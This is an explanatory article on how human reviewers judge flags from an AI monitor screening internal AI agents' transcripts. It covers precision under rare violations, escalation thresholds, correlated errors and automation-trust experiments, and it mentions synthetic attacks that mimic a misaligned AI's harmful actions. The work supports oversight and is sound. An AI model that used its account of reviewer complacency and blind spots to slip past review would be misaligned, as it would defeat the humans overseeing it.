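# Can outcome feedback calibrate human reviewers' reliance on AI flags?

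## How human review of AI flags works and where outcomes enter

Human review of AI flags is a form of oversight that starts with one AI system, the monitor, screening the work of another. The monitor flags any case that may be a violation, meaning the kind of case it is meant to catch. A human reviewer then decides whether to escalate the flagged case for further action or dismiss it. Content moderation and computer security use much the same process.

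When deciding, the reviewer usually does not know whether the flag is right. Sometimes the truth comes out later, when an investigation establishes what an AI system was doing or the case turns out to have been a test with a known answer. Outcome feedback is information about what was true of a case, given to the reviewer after the decision. People who keep finding out when a monitor was right and when it was wrong should, over time, come to trust its flags about as much as its accuracy warrants. Researchers call this match between trust and reliability calibration. Whether people learn this way is a difficult empirical question.

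### The review pipeline

Leading AI companies are giving more of their internal work, including safety research and model training, to AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how companies monitor these agents. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and choose a response. The monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, so reviewers can respond to a harmful action but cannot stop it from happening.

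*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters between the monitor and the reviewer can discard flagged transcripts, and that people read only a small subset of flagged cases. A reviewer's impression of the monitor therefore depends partly on which cases the filters pass on.

Many monitors give each case a score, and operators choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless cases. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), operators in practice start from the share of harmless cases they have the capacity to review, not from a target for how many flags should be true. Some monitors cannot keep the share of harmless cases they flag low enough to match a small review capacity. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 2% of harmless transcripts,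 every threshold that flags anything will flag at least 2% of them.

Outcomes can come from follow-up on real cases or from cases with answers known in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic build what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take, and check whether their monitors flag them. GovAI recommends that companies also report how many of the synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers are escalated. The purpose of that recommendation is measurement, but mixing these cases in with real ones also lets a company tell reviewers afterwards whether they decided correctly.

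### What a flag is worth when violations are rare

Suppose a company screens 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation (the base rate). The monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. Each transcript ends up in one of four groups.

| | Violation | Not a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true flags | 999 false flags | 1,089 |
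| Not flagged | 10 misses | 98,901 correct silences | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor sorts about 99% of the transcripts correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Of the 1,089 flags in the reviewer's queue, 90 are true. The share of flags that are true is called the monitor's precision, or positive predictive value. Here it is 8.3%, or about one flag in twelve.

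If *h* is the share of violations that the monitor catches, *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same result is easier to see in odds. Before screening, the odds that a transcript is a violation are 1 to 999. The monitor flags violations 90 times as often as it flags harmless transcripts, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. The flag is very informative, but it is still probably wrong. With the same monitor, precision would be 48% if 1 in 100 transcripts were violations, and 99% in a test set where half were.

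People tend to find this surprising. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a medical test with nearly the same numbers, in which a positive result means only about a 9% chance of disease. It uses the test to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging a case only on the evidence about it and neglecting how rare the condition is.

Researchers add to the confusion by using "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. It usually means the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which is 1% in the example. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), a study of security analysts who judge alarms about attacks on computer networks, instead uses it for the share of alarms that are false, which is 92% in the example. Even a 1% rate on the usual measure produces 10,000 false alarms for every million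 harmless actions, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

Ten of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts contain violations, about 1 in 9,900, so a reviewer who treats an unflagged transcript as safe will almost always be right. This is largely because violations are rare, since a transcript picked at random would be safe 99.9% of the time.

This also happens with warning systems that don't use AI. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because the dangerous condition is usually so rare. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) analyzed the same problem in devices that warn drivers of an impending crash.

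### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what people do with such systems come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to stop checking the machine or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

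*Trust in automation*, a later review of the same field by Lee and See, gives examples of both misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For a reviewer, misuse means escalating a transcript merely because the monitor flagged it, and disuse means dismissing flags without reading them.

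Parasuraman and Riley write that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, often because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. In the running example, the monitor would have to cut its wrong flags from 1% of harmless transcripts to about 0.09% to make half of its flags true while still catching 90% of violations.

People who respond weakly to a poor alarm may be acting sensibly. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues, participants worked on a tracking task while warnings of differing precision interrupted them, with bonuses and penalties for both accurate tracking and quick responses. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. At middling to low precision, response times split into a fast group and a slow one. These strategies were close to optimal given the bonuses and penalties. The experiment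 was preliminary, and it measured response speed, whereas a reviewer of transcripts must choose between two verdicts. Still, it shows why a count of ignored flags cannot by itself establish disuse. A reviewer who reads all 1,089 flagged transcripts and dismisses 999 of them may be relying on the monitor as much as its precision warrants.

### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback covers one case at a time. For example, a reviewer learns that a transcript they dismissed was a violation. Cumulative feedback gives totals of the reviewer's and the monitor's correct and wrong decisions over many cases. A reviewer might learn, for instance, that 17 of the last 200 flags were true. Totals save reviewers from keeping count themselves, which matters when true flags are rare, but they can also make poor reviewing look accurate. A reviewer who dismissed every flag in the example without reading it would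 be right 999 times and wrong 90 times, which is over 91% correct, but would miss every violation the monitor caught.

Neither kind explains why a judgement was good or bad. Psychologists who study judgement call information that does "cognitive feedback". Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues divide it into the three types named in the title of their paper, *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. For a reviewer, task information would be which features of a transcript are actually associated with violations, and cognitive information would be which features the reviewer has been weighing. Functional validity information would describe how well the reviewer's judgements match the truth.

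The distinction matters because earlier research found that people reach higher levels of achievement with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback. Goldsberry, in *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment*, suspected that this was partly because of how predictable the tasks were. Outcomes are a poor guide when a task is unpredictable, since a sound judgement will sometimes turn out wrong and a careless one right. But predictability cannot be the whole explanation, because Adelman, in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, found that cognitive feedback kept its advantage even in a perfectly predictable task, provided the content of the task gave people no hint of how it worked. In these studies, people had to learn how several cues relate to an outcome. Learning how far to believe a monitor may be easier, because the monitor has already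 combined the cues into a flag.

An AI's explanation differs from outcome feedback. It can accompany a flag before the reviewer decides, and it describes the monitor's reasons without establishing whether they were good. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes this distinction and treats outcomes as the way people learn, over repeated trials, how their own skill compares with the AI's. The paper cites a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decision making, only 6 of which gave participants outcome feedback.

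### Five conditions

For outcome feedback to calibrate reviewers, five conditions must hold. Reviewers must see the outcomes, and the outcomes must be informative about the monitor. Reviewers' beliefs about the monitor must then become more accurate, their decisions must follow those beliefs, and what they learned must still be true when they apply it.

Outcomes are easy to show people in a laboratory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports experiments on advice from language models, notes that explicit feedback may be rare in more realistic settings. It may come late, as with financial or dietary advice, or never, as with historical and political questions that nobody decisively resolves. Feedback on a dismissed flag is also liable to be late or missing, because there is little reason to reopen a case once the reviewer has closed it.

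Even when a reviewer finds out the outcome of a flag, they may learn very little from it. One false flag is unremarkable whether the monitor's precision is 8% or 50%. The reviewer needs a series of cases with correctly reported outcomes to tell two such monitors apart.

People do not always act on what they believe about automation. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which experience and information feed a person's beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as circumstances allow. In this framework, reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Outcome feedback enters at the start of the sequence, and people may fail to draw the right belief from it, or may form the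 right belief and not act on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or for whom the effort outweighs the benefit. Similarly, a reviewer with a long queue could know that one flag in twelve is true and still skim past the true one.

Finally, what reviewers have correctly learned can become outdated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to re-evaluate a monitoring system whenever the agent, the tools, the environment or the mix of cases changes. Reviewers also need to update their habits after such changes, even if the monitor stays the same. If the base rate in the example rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, nearly half of the flags would be true, and reviewers who had learned to expect one in twelve would trust the monitor far too little.

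The answer may well differ between conditions. An experiment that shows every participant the true outcome after every case creates the first condition itself, so a good result does not show what happens to reviewers whose outcomes arrive late or not at all.

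## What it means for reliance on a flag to be calibrated

Researchers need a standard for how much reliance is right to judge whether outcome feedback improves reviewers' reliance on flags. They usually use Lee and See's terms for poorly calibrated trust. Overtrust exceeds what the automation can do and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of what it can do and can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose 5% of one monitor's flags are true and 50% of another's. A reviewer who expects 20% of the first monitor's flags to be true and 25% of the second's has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability has produced only a small difference in trust.

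Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be specific. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions of the automation to different degrees, so a reviewer might believe a monitor's flags about leaked passwords but doubt its flags about sabotaged code. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes as the automation's capability changes from moment to moment, including when a new situation affects that capability. A reviewer with low temporal specificity might keep believing flags for weeks after an update made the monitor worse.

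These definitions compare trust, which is an attitude, with a capability, but the two have no common unit. A simple remedy for flags is to ask reviewers how likely a flag is to be true and compare their answers with the monitor's precision.

### Right on average, wrong about which flags

A reviewer can pass that test and still be unable to tell good flags from bad. The monitor in the earlier example raises 1,089 flags, of which 90 are true. Suppose 189 of the flags are about attempts to switch off logging, and 80 of those are true, a precision of 42%. The other 900 are about unusual network connections, and only 10 of those are true, a precision of 1.1%.

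A reviewer who gives every flag an 8.3% chance of being true is calibrated on average, expecting 90 true flags and getting 90. But this reviewer underrates the logging flags by a factor of five and overrates the network flags by a factor of seven. Cumulative feedback that gave only one total for the whole queue could easily lead a reviewer to make these errors. Separate totals for each kind of flag would help, but the reviewer still would not know which 80 of the 189 logging flags were true.

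*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models' confidence in their own answers. Calibration means that the confidence reflects the average error rate, and discrimination means that it separates the errors from the valid answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model with weak discrimination has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

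*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both qualities in people. The 301 participants read language models' explanations of their answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With the models' default explanations, people tended to overestimate accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the result suggests that people discriminate better when they get information that varies from case to case.

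### Flags and silence

A monitor also gives reviewers information when it does not flag a case. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is not taking precautions when there is no warning. Most researchers now use "reliance" for any weight people give to automation, so Meyer's narrower sense is easier to follow if we call it "reliance on silence".

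Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) say in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend on precision, the share of warnings that are true. Reliance on silence should instead depend on the share of silences that are correct, which falls as the monitor misses more violations. In the running example, that share is 98,901 out of 98,911.

Reviewers therefore need separate evidence about flagged and unflagged transcripts. Someone who learned the outcome of all 1,089 flags would know the monitor's exact precision on them but nothing about its misses. The same 90 true flags and 999 false ones could have come from 100,000 transcripts that contained 1,000 violations, of which the monitor caught only 9%. The unflagged transcripts would then contain 910 violations, about 1 in 109, instead of the 10 in the original example. Only outcomes for unflagged transcripts can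 show reviewers which case they are in.

People may not judge a system's flags and its all-clears separately, even when they learn the outcomes for both. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In some blocks of trials, a red cue (digit present) or a green cue (digit absent) came before each image, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Their compliance with the red cue did not depend on how often the green cue was correct. But their use of the green cue did depend on how often the red cue was correct. They relied on green when 95% of red cues were correct but not when 75% were, although green was correct 90% of the time in both conditions.

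One earlier explanation for this pattern was that people notice false alarms more readily than misses. That fits poorly here, since the feedback made both equally visible. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something, so any sign of unreliability makes them more cautious. The groups were small and half of the images contained the target, so the experiment is only weak evidence about a queue in which violations are rare. If the effect does carry over, a monitor with 8% precision could lead reviewers to distrust it when it raises no flag, even though it is almost always correct in those cases.

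Researchers can observe compliance and reliance on silence directly, without guessing at the psychology behind them, which is why *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms. It also notes that an inappropriate amount of either behaviour can be a sign of misuse or disuse. A high escalation rate can't be judged good or bad without something to compare it with.

### When a reviewer should escalate

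Probability theory supplies the comparison. A rational reviewer starts from the odds that a transcript is a violation before anyone has looked at it, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence turns up for violations as for harmless transcripts. If the flag and the reviewer's own reading are independent given the truth, then

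posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's evidence.

In the running example the flag's ratio is 90, and the flag alone brings the probability to the familiar 8.3%.

Whether 8.3% is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C_F* be the cost of a needless escalation and *C_M* the cost of a missed violation. If the probability of a violation is *p*, dismissing the case costs *p* × *C_M* on average and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) × *C_F*. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

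*p* > *C_F* / (*C_F* + *C_M*).

If a needless escalation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed violation as a loss of 50, the threshold for escalating a flag is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance that it is a real violation. Before the reviewer reads anything, each flag in the queue already has about an 8% chance. Escalating all 1,089 flags would give a total loss of 999, compared with 4,500 for dismissing them all. A reviewer who dismisses flags because 92% of them are false is therefore making a mistake, even though the percentage is correct.

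The same reviewer would be right if a missed violation were only five times as bad as a needless escalation. The threshold would then be 17%, and a flag alone would not justify escalation. How bad a needless escalation is also depends on what else the investigators could have done with the time, so it is worse when they are busy.

Reviewers usually read the transcript, and how much their reading should count depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of violations suspicious and 90% of harmless transcripts clean. A suspicious reading then raises the probability that a flagged transcript is a violation from 8.3% to 45%. A clean reading lowers it to 1%, which is below the threshold, so the reviewer should dismiss the flag. A reviewer who is right about only 70% of each group should escalate even after a clean reading, because the probability is still 3.7%, which is above the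 threshold. A clean reading outweighs the flag only if it is at least 4.5 times as common among harmless transcripts as among violations.

So two reviewers with the same monitor and the same costs can be right to treat the same flag differently. To calibrate their reliance, reviewers have to learn from outcomes how good their own reading is, as well as how good the monitor is.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a cruder standard, under which users should do the task themselves if they discriminate better than the alarm system and otherwise rely on the system. Some researchers think people do something like this by comparing their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves. The odds formula is better than the crude rule because it also uses the weaker source, which usually still contains some information. But people often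 fall short of even the crude rule. According to the same paper, most studies find that users follow alarm systems too little, and person and system together often do worse than the system would alone. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment also discriminated less well than if they had always followed the cues.

### When the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is valid only if the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the monitor's. They often won't be, because the reviewer and the monitor may react to the same surface features. For example, if an agent deletes a folder called "backups" during a routine clean-up, both could raise a false alarm.

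Suppose the stronger reviewer still finds 90% of the flagged violations suspicious, but also 60% of the falsely flagged transcripts, because whatever misled the monitor tends to mislead the reviewer too. The 1,089 flags then divide as follows.

| | Suspicious reading | Clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 81 true, 100 false (45% true) | 9 true, 899 false (1.0% true) |
| Shared errors | 81 true, 599 false (12% true) | 9 true, 400 false (2.2% true) |

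When the reviewer and the monitor share errors, the reviewer's agreement adds very little evidence of a violation. A reviewer who treated that agreement as independent confirmation would put the chance of a violation at 45% when it is 12%. A clean reading is also weaker evidence. It leaves a 2.2% chance of a violation, so it no longer justifies dismissing the flag.

This affects what kind of feedback is useful. A company that tested its reviewers on a random sample of transcripts would overestimate how well they judge flagged ones, because flagged transcripts are a mix of violations and the harmless transcripts most likely to fool reviewers. Separate totals for the reviewer and the monitor would also hide the problem, because each can have a good record while both fail on the same cases. Reviewers would need to know how often flags turn out to be correct on transcripts they found suspicious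 themselves, and how often on transcripts they did not.

### Two ways to score reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds three competing definitions. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, that people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Another ten used a refinement of that view from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

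Schemmer and colleagues' concern was that a correct final answer does not show that someone relied on the AI well, since the person might have given the same answer without it. In their procedure, people first decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. The researchers set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two scores from the rest:

- relative AI reliance = the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was at first wrong and the AI right
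- relative self-reliance = the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which the person was at first right and the AI wrong.

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants scored 30% on AI reliance and 72% on self-reliance. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, AI reliance rose to 39% and self-reliance barely changed. The researchers concluded that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would have lowered self-reliance.

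The experiment also shows a weakness of scoring by outcomes. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. Participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own. If a participant had known the AI's general accuracy, they could sensibly have followed its advice every time, but they would then have scored zero on self-reliance.

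Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make this objection in general terms. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is scored by outcomes, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead call it appropriate for a person to follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than that person would.

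In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add that scoring reliance by outcomes can give contradictory results. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts 18 of its 20 errors and rejects 5 of its 80 correct answers. The person gets 77 cases right, fewer than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. Yet 18 of the person's 23 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which traditionally counts as too much reliance. Guo and colleagues argue that such scoring doesn't separate the difficulty of forming a correct belief about how likely the AI is to be right from the difficulty of making the best choice given that belief.

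Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how reliable it is. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then split the person's shortfall from the ideal into two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

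The two methods are easiest to compare on the same queue. Suppose a reviewer has no time to read the transcripts and would dismiss them all if the monitor had not flagged them. The reviewer knows only whether each flag concerns logging or network connections, and the losses are again 1 and 50. Guo and colleagues divide losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over always following the better single source, but the table shows them undivided.

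| Policy | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Total cost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate only logging flags | 89% | 89% | 609 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalate every flag | 100% | 0% | 999 | 390 | 0 |
| Escalate 189 flags at random | 17% | 83% | 3,892 | 0 | 3,283 |
| Dismiss every flag | 0% | 100% | 4,500 | 3,891 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues' scores identify the one policy that distinguishes between flags. In the other three rows the scores add up to 100%, as they will for anyone who is equally likely to escalate true and false flags. But the scores don't show that escalating everything is better than dismissing everything, which costs over four times as much. Guo and colleagues' method does, because it accounts for costs and for how common true flags are.

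A reviewer who escalates everything may be unable to tell the two kinds of flag apart, yet the whole loss counts as reliance loss, because someone who follows every flag cannot be choosing the wrong ones to follow. The two losses also do not separate wrong beliefs from wrong choices. The reliance loss is the same whether a reviewer dismisses every flag because they underestimated the monitor's precision or because they estimated it correctly but applied the wrong threshold.

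Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If the same is true of flag review, feedback that only corrects a reviewer's overall trust in the monitor will not improve their decisions much.

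The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain, though, because when nearly every case is unique, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the answers, which brings back some of the hindsight they object to. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead.

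The simpler measure has practical advantages. It needs only counts, so nobody has to agree on how serious a missed violation is or estimate a probability for each transcript. Luck, the problem in the loan example, also distorts a score based on hundreds of cases less than a verdict on one, because good and bad luck tend to even out. The measure is also more informative than a count of how often people follow the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of such a count with an AI that is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases. A person who follows it 7 times could make anywhere from 4 to 10 correct decisions, depending on which cases they choose.

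Schemmer and colleagues' method requires people to decide before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may stick to their first answer. Flag review normally lacks this step, because a transcript reaches the reviewer only after the monitor has flagged it. A company that wanted the method's scores would have to mix in unflagged transcripts and hide which ones were flagged until the reviewer had made a first decision.

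It would also have to repeat the measurement as reviewers gained experience. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score each interaction separately and that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time.

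## What automation research predicts about learning from outcomes

By the early 1990s, human-factors researchers were studying how reliance on automation develops. Their participants ran simulated factories and cockpits using automatic controllers and alarms that sometimes failed. Lee and See later combined the results in a model in which people's trust in automation affects what they observe about it, which in turn affects their trust.

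### The trust–reliance loop

In this model, a person's beliefs about the automation affect their trust in it, trust affects whether they intend to rely on it, and that intention affects whether they do. Workload and perceived risk also affect the intention. How much the person relies on the automation then affects how much of its performance they see, and what they see changes their beliefs.

Lee and See draw three conclusions from this. People tend not to use automation they distrust, so they learn little about it and have no reason to start trusting it. They may check trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the automation occasionally fails. Small differences in trust between people can also grow. Someone slightly more trusting switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone slightly less trusting stays with manual control and never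 sees it work.

Two reviewers could see the same outcomes and end up relying on a monitor's flags differently. Suppose half of the flags are true, and both reviewers investigate a flag only if they think it has at least a 30% chance of being true. They find out whether a flag was true only by investigating it. One starts out as if they had already seen 10 flags, 5 of them true, and the other as if 4 of the 10 had been true. The first four flags they both investigate turn out to be false, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening. The more trusting reviewer's estimate falls to 5 out of 14, or 36%, so they keep investigating and will probably learn that half the flags are true. The other reviewer's estimate falls to 4 out of 14, or 29%, so they stop investigating and never learn this.

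Outcome feedback on every flag would help the second reviewer, who would learn the outcomes without investigating. If five of the next ten flags were true, their estimate would rise to 9 out of 24, or 38%, and they would start investigating again. Feedback only on escalated flags would not help, because this reviewer has stopped escalating them.

How much people can learn about automation without relying on it depends on what the automation does. Lee and See point out that operators can watch a system that highlights possible targets even if they ignore its advice, but they cannot watch an automatic pump controller work unless they switch it on. An AI monitor falls between the two because reviewers see every flag, including those they dismiss, but don't see whether a dismissed flag was right.

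Reviewers who talk to each other may still differ in how much they trust AI flags. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated teams whose members took turns using the automation and discussed it. The members' trust did not converge over time, which the researchers say is consistent with data from real people. They suggest that structured debriefs or shared displays of feedback about the automation might help.

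### The pasteurization experiments

Much of the evidence for the loop comes from a simulated milk pasteurization plant. John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments in which operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Lee and Neville Moray also published work from this project in 1992 and 1994.

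In the first experiment, the effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials. Lee and See describe the response as exponential, with the largest drop in trust immediately after a fault and smaller effects later. Trust also takes time to recover. They call this sluggishness inertia, and a simple equation shows what it could mean for a reviewer who is estimating a monitor's precision:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (outcome − old estimate).

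The outcome is 1 for a true flag and 0 for a false one, and *k* sets how quickly the reviewer learns. If *k* is 0.1, the reviewer closes half the gap between an outdated estimate and the truth after about 7 outcomes, on average. But when only 8.3% of flags are true, the estimate is typically off by about 6 percentage points, and a single true flag raises it from 8% to 17%. If *k* is 0.01, the typical error falls to 2 points, but closing half the gap takes 69 outcomes. Some inertia is therefore useful when true flags are rare, although it makes reviewers slower to notice that a monitor has changed.

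In John Lee's second experiment, a time-series model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. The model included operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases for or against automation as well as their trust, so this close fit does not measure the effect of trust alone. The model also described operators' behaviour in the third experiment, which involved different faults, and the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. People who see the same outcomes may therefore still settle on different levels of reliance.

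In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. If reviewers respond in the same way, many false flags about network connections could also make them distrust the same monitor's flags about logging. A separate monitor for logging might avoid this.

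Both projects found that operators monitored automation more closely when they trusted it less. This complicates the prediction that distrust perpetuates itself. A distrustful reviewer might dismiss flags without reading the transcripts and learn nothing, or might read them more carefully than a trusting colleague would and learn more.

Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether trust recovers. According to Lee and See, operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment did not fully regain their trust when the automation became more reliable. This may be because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automation work. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) cites driving studies in which trust recovered fully with further experience. Complete outcome feedback should solve the problem if operators in the older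 experiment distrusted the automation only because they had stopped seeing it work, but it will help less if bad first impressions persist for other reasons.

Some results from the 1990s have not replicated well. Jieun Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, rebuilt Muir and Moray's task and could not reproduce their account of how trust develops. The original operators' trust first rested on faith that the machine would cope in future, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability best predicted trust throughout. Unlike the original operators, the new participants also used automatic control more than manual control, and they still performed well.

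In the replication described in Jieun Lee's thesis, participants saw an on-screen score showing the share of milk they had successfully pasteurized, and they rated their trust after every run. The thesis concludes that faults had a relatively small effect on trust in this kind of task. But Lee and See had reported from the earlier research that a small fault with unpredictable results could damage trust more than a large fault. The experiments were small, and people now have far more experience of automation, so the older estimates of how strongly errors affect trust may not apply to today's reviewers.

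### Complacency

If people check trusted automation less, they should miss more of its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people over four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, participants had to catch it.

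Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the procedure for 24 of the participants in these sessions. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 malfunctions caught per block. For the others, it alternated between those two levels from block to block.

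People using a system with constant reliability soon became much worse at catching its misses. Those whose system varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the misses after the fourth block. When the researchers switched off the automated monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the others.

Participants in this experiment got clearer feedback on the malfunctions they caught than on those they missed. When they caught one, the pointer on the gauge returned to the centre immediately. When they missed one, the fault disappeared after 10 seconds, and a green "OK" light stayed on the whole time. Someone not looking at the gauge would have had little chance of learning that the system had failed.

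This fits Lee and See's account of how faults go unnoticed, but that account does not explain why participants whose system caught only 56% of malfunctions were no better at monitoring it than those whose system caught 87.5%. If people checked less because they had judged the system to be reliable, the group with the poor system should have checked more. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than the level of reliability, because people settle on a view of automation too early when its performance never changes. A reviewer could therefore become complacent even about a monitor that consistently performs poorly.

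Workload also mattered. Participants caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether the system's reliability was constant or variable. Lee and See report that researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the multiple-task experiments with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. A reviewer who handles flags alongside other work may therefore be more likely to miss the AI's failures than one who only reviews flags.

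Low detection rates could have a cause other than complacency. Lee and See mention Moray's view that people may sensibly limit their checking when failures are unlikely and other tasks need attention. In the experiment, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel. But the variable-reliability group caught more failures without doing significantly worse at either task, so checking less does not seem to have helped the other group with those tasks.

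In another flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and were then substantially better at detecting the automation's failures. Reviewers could similarly judge a batch of transcripts without seeing the monitor's flags. If they then learned the outcomes, they would also find out what the monitor had missed.

### Responses to warnings

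Flags are more like warnings than like automatic pumps, because a person must still decide how to respond to them. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did a visual detection task in a simulated production environment, with warnings that were valid in some conditions and not in others. Their performance improved during the experiment and they partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end.

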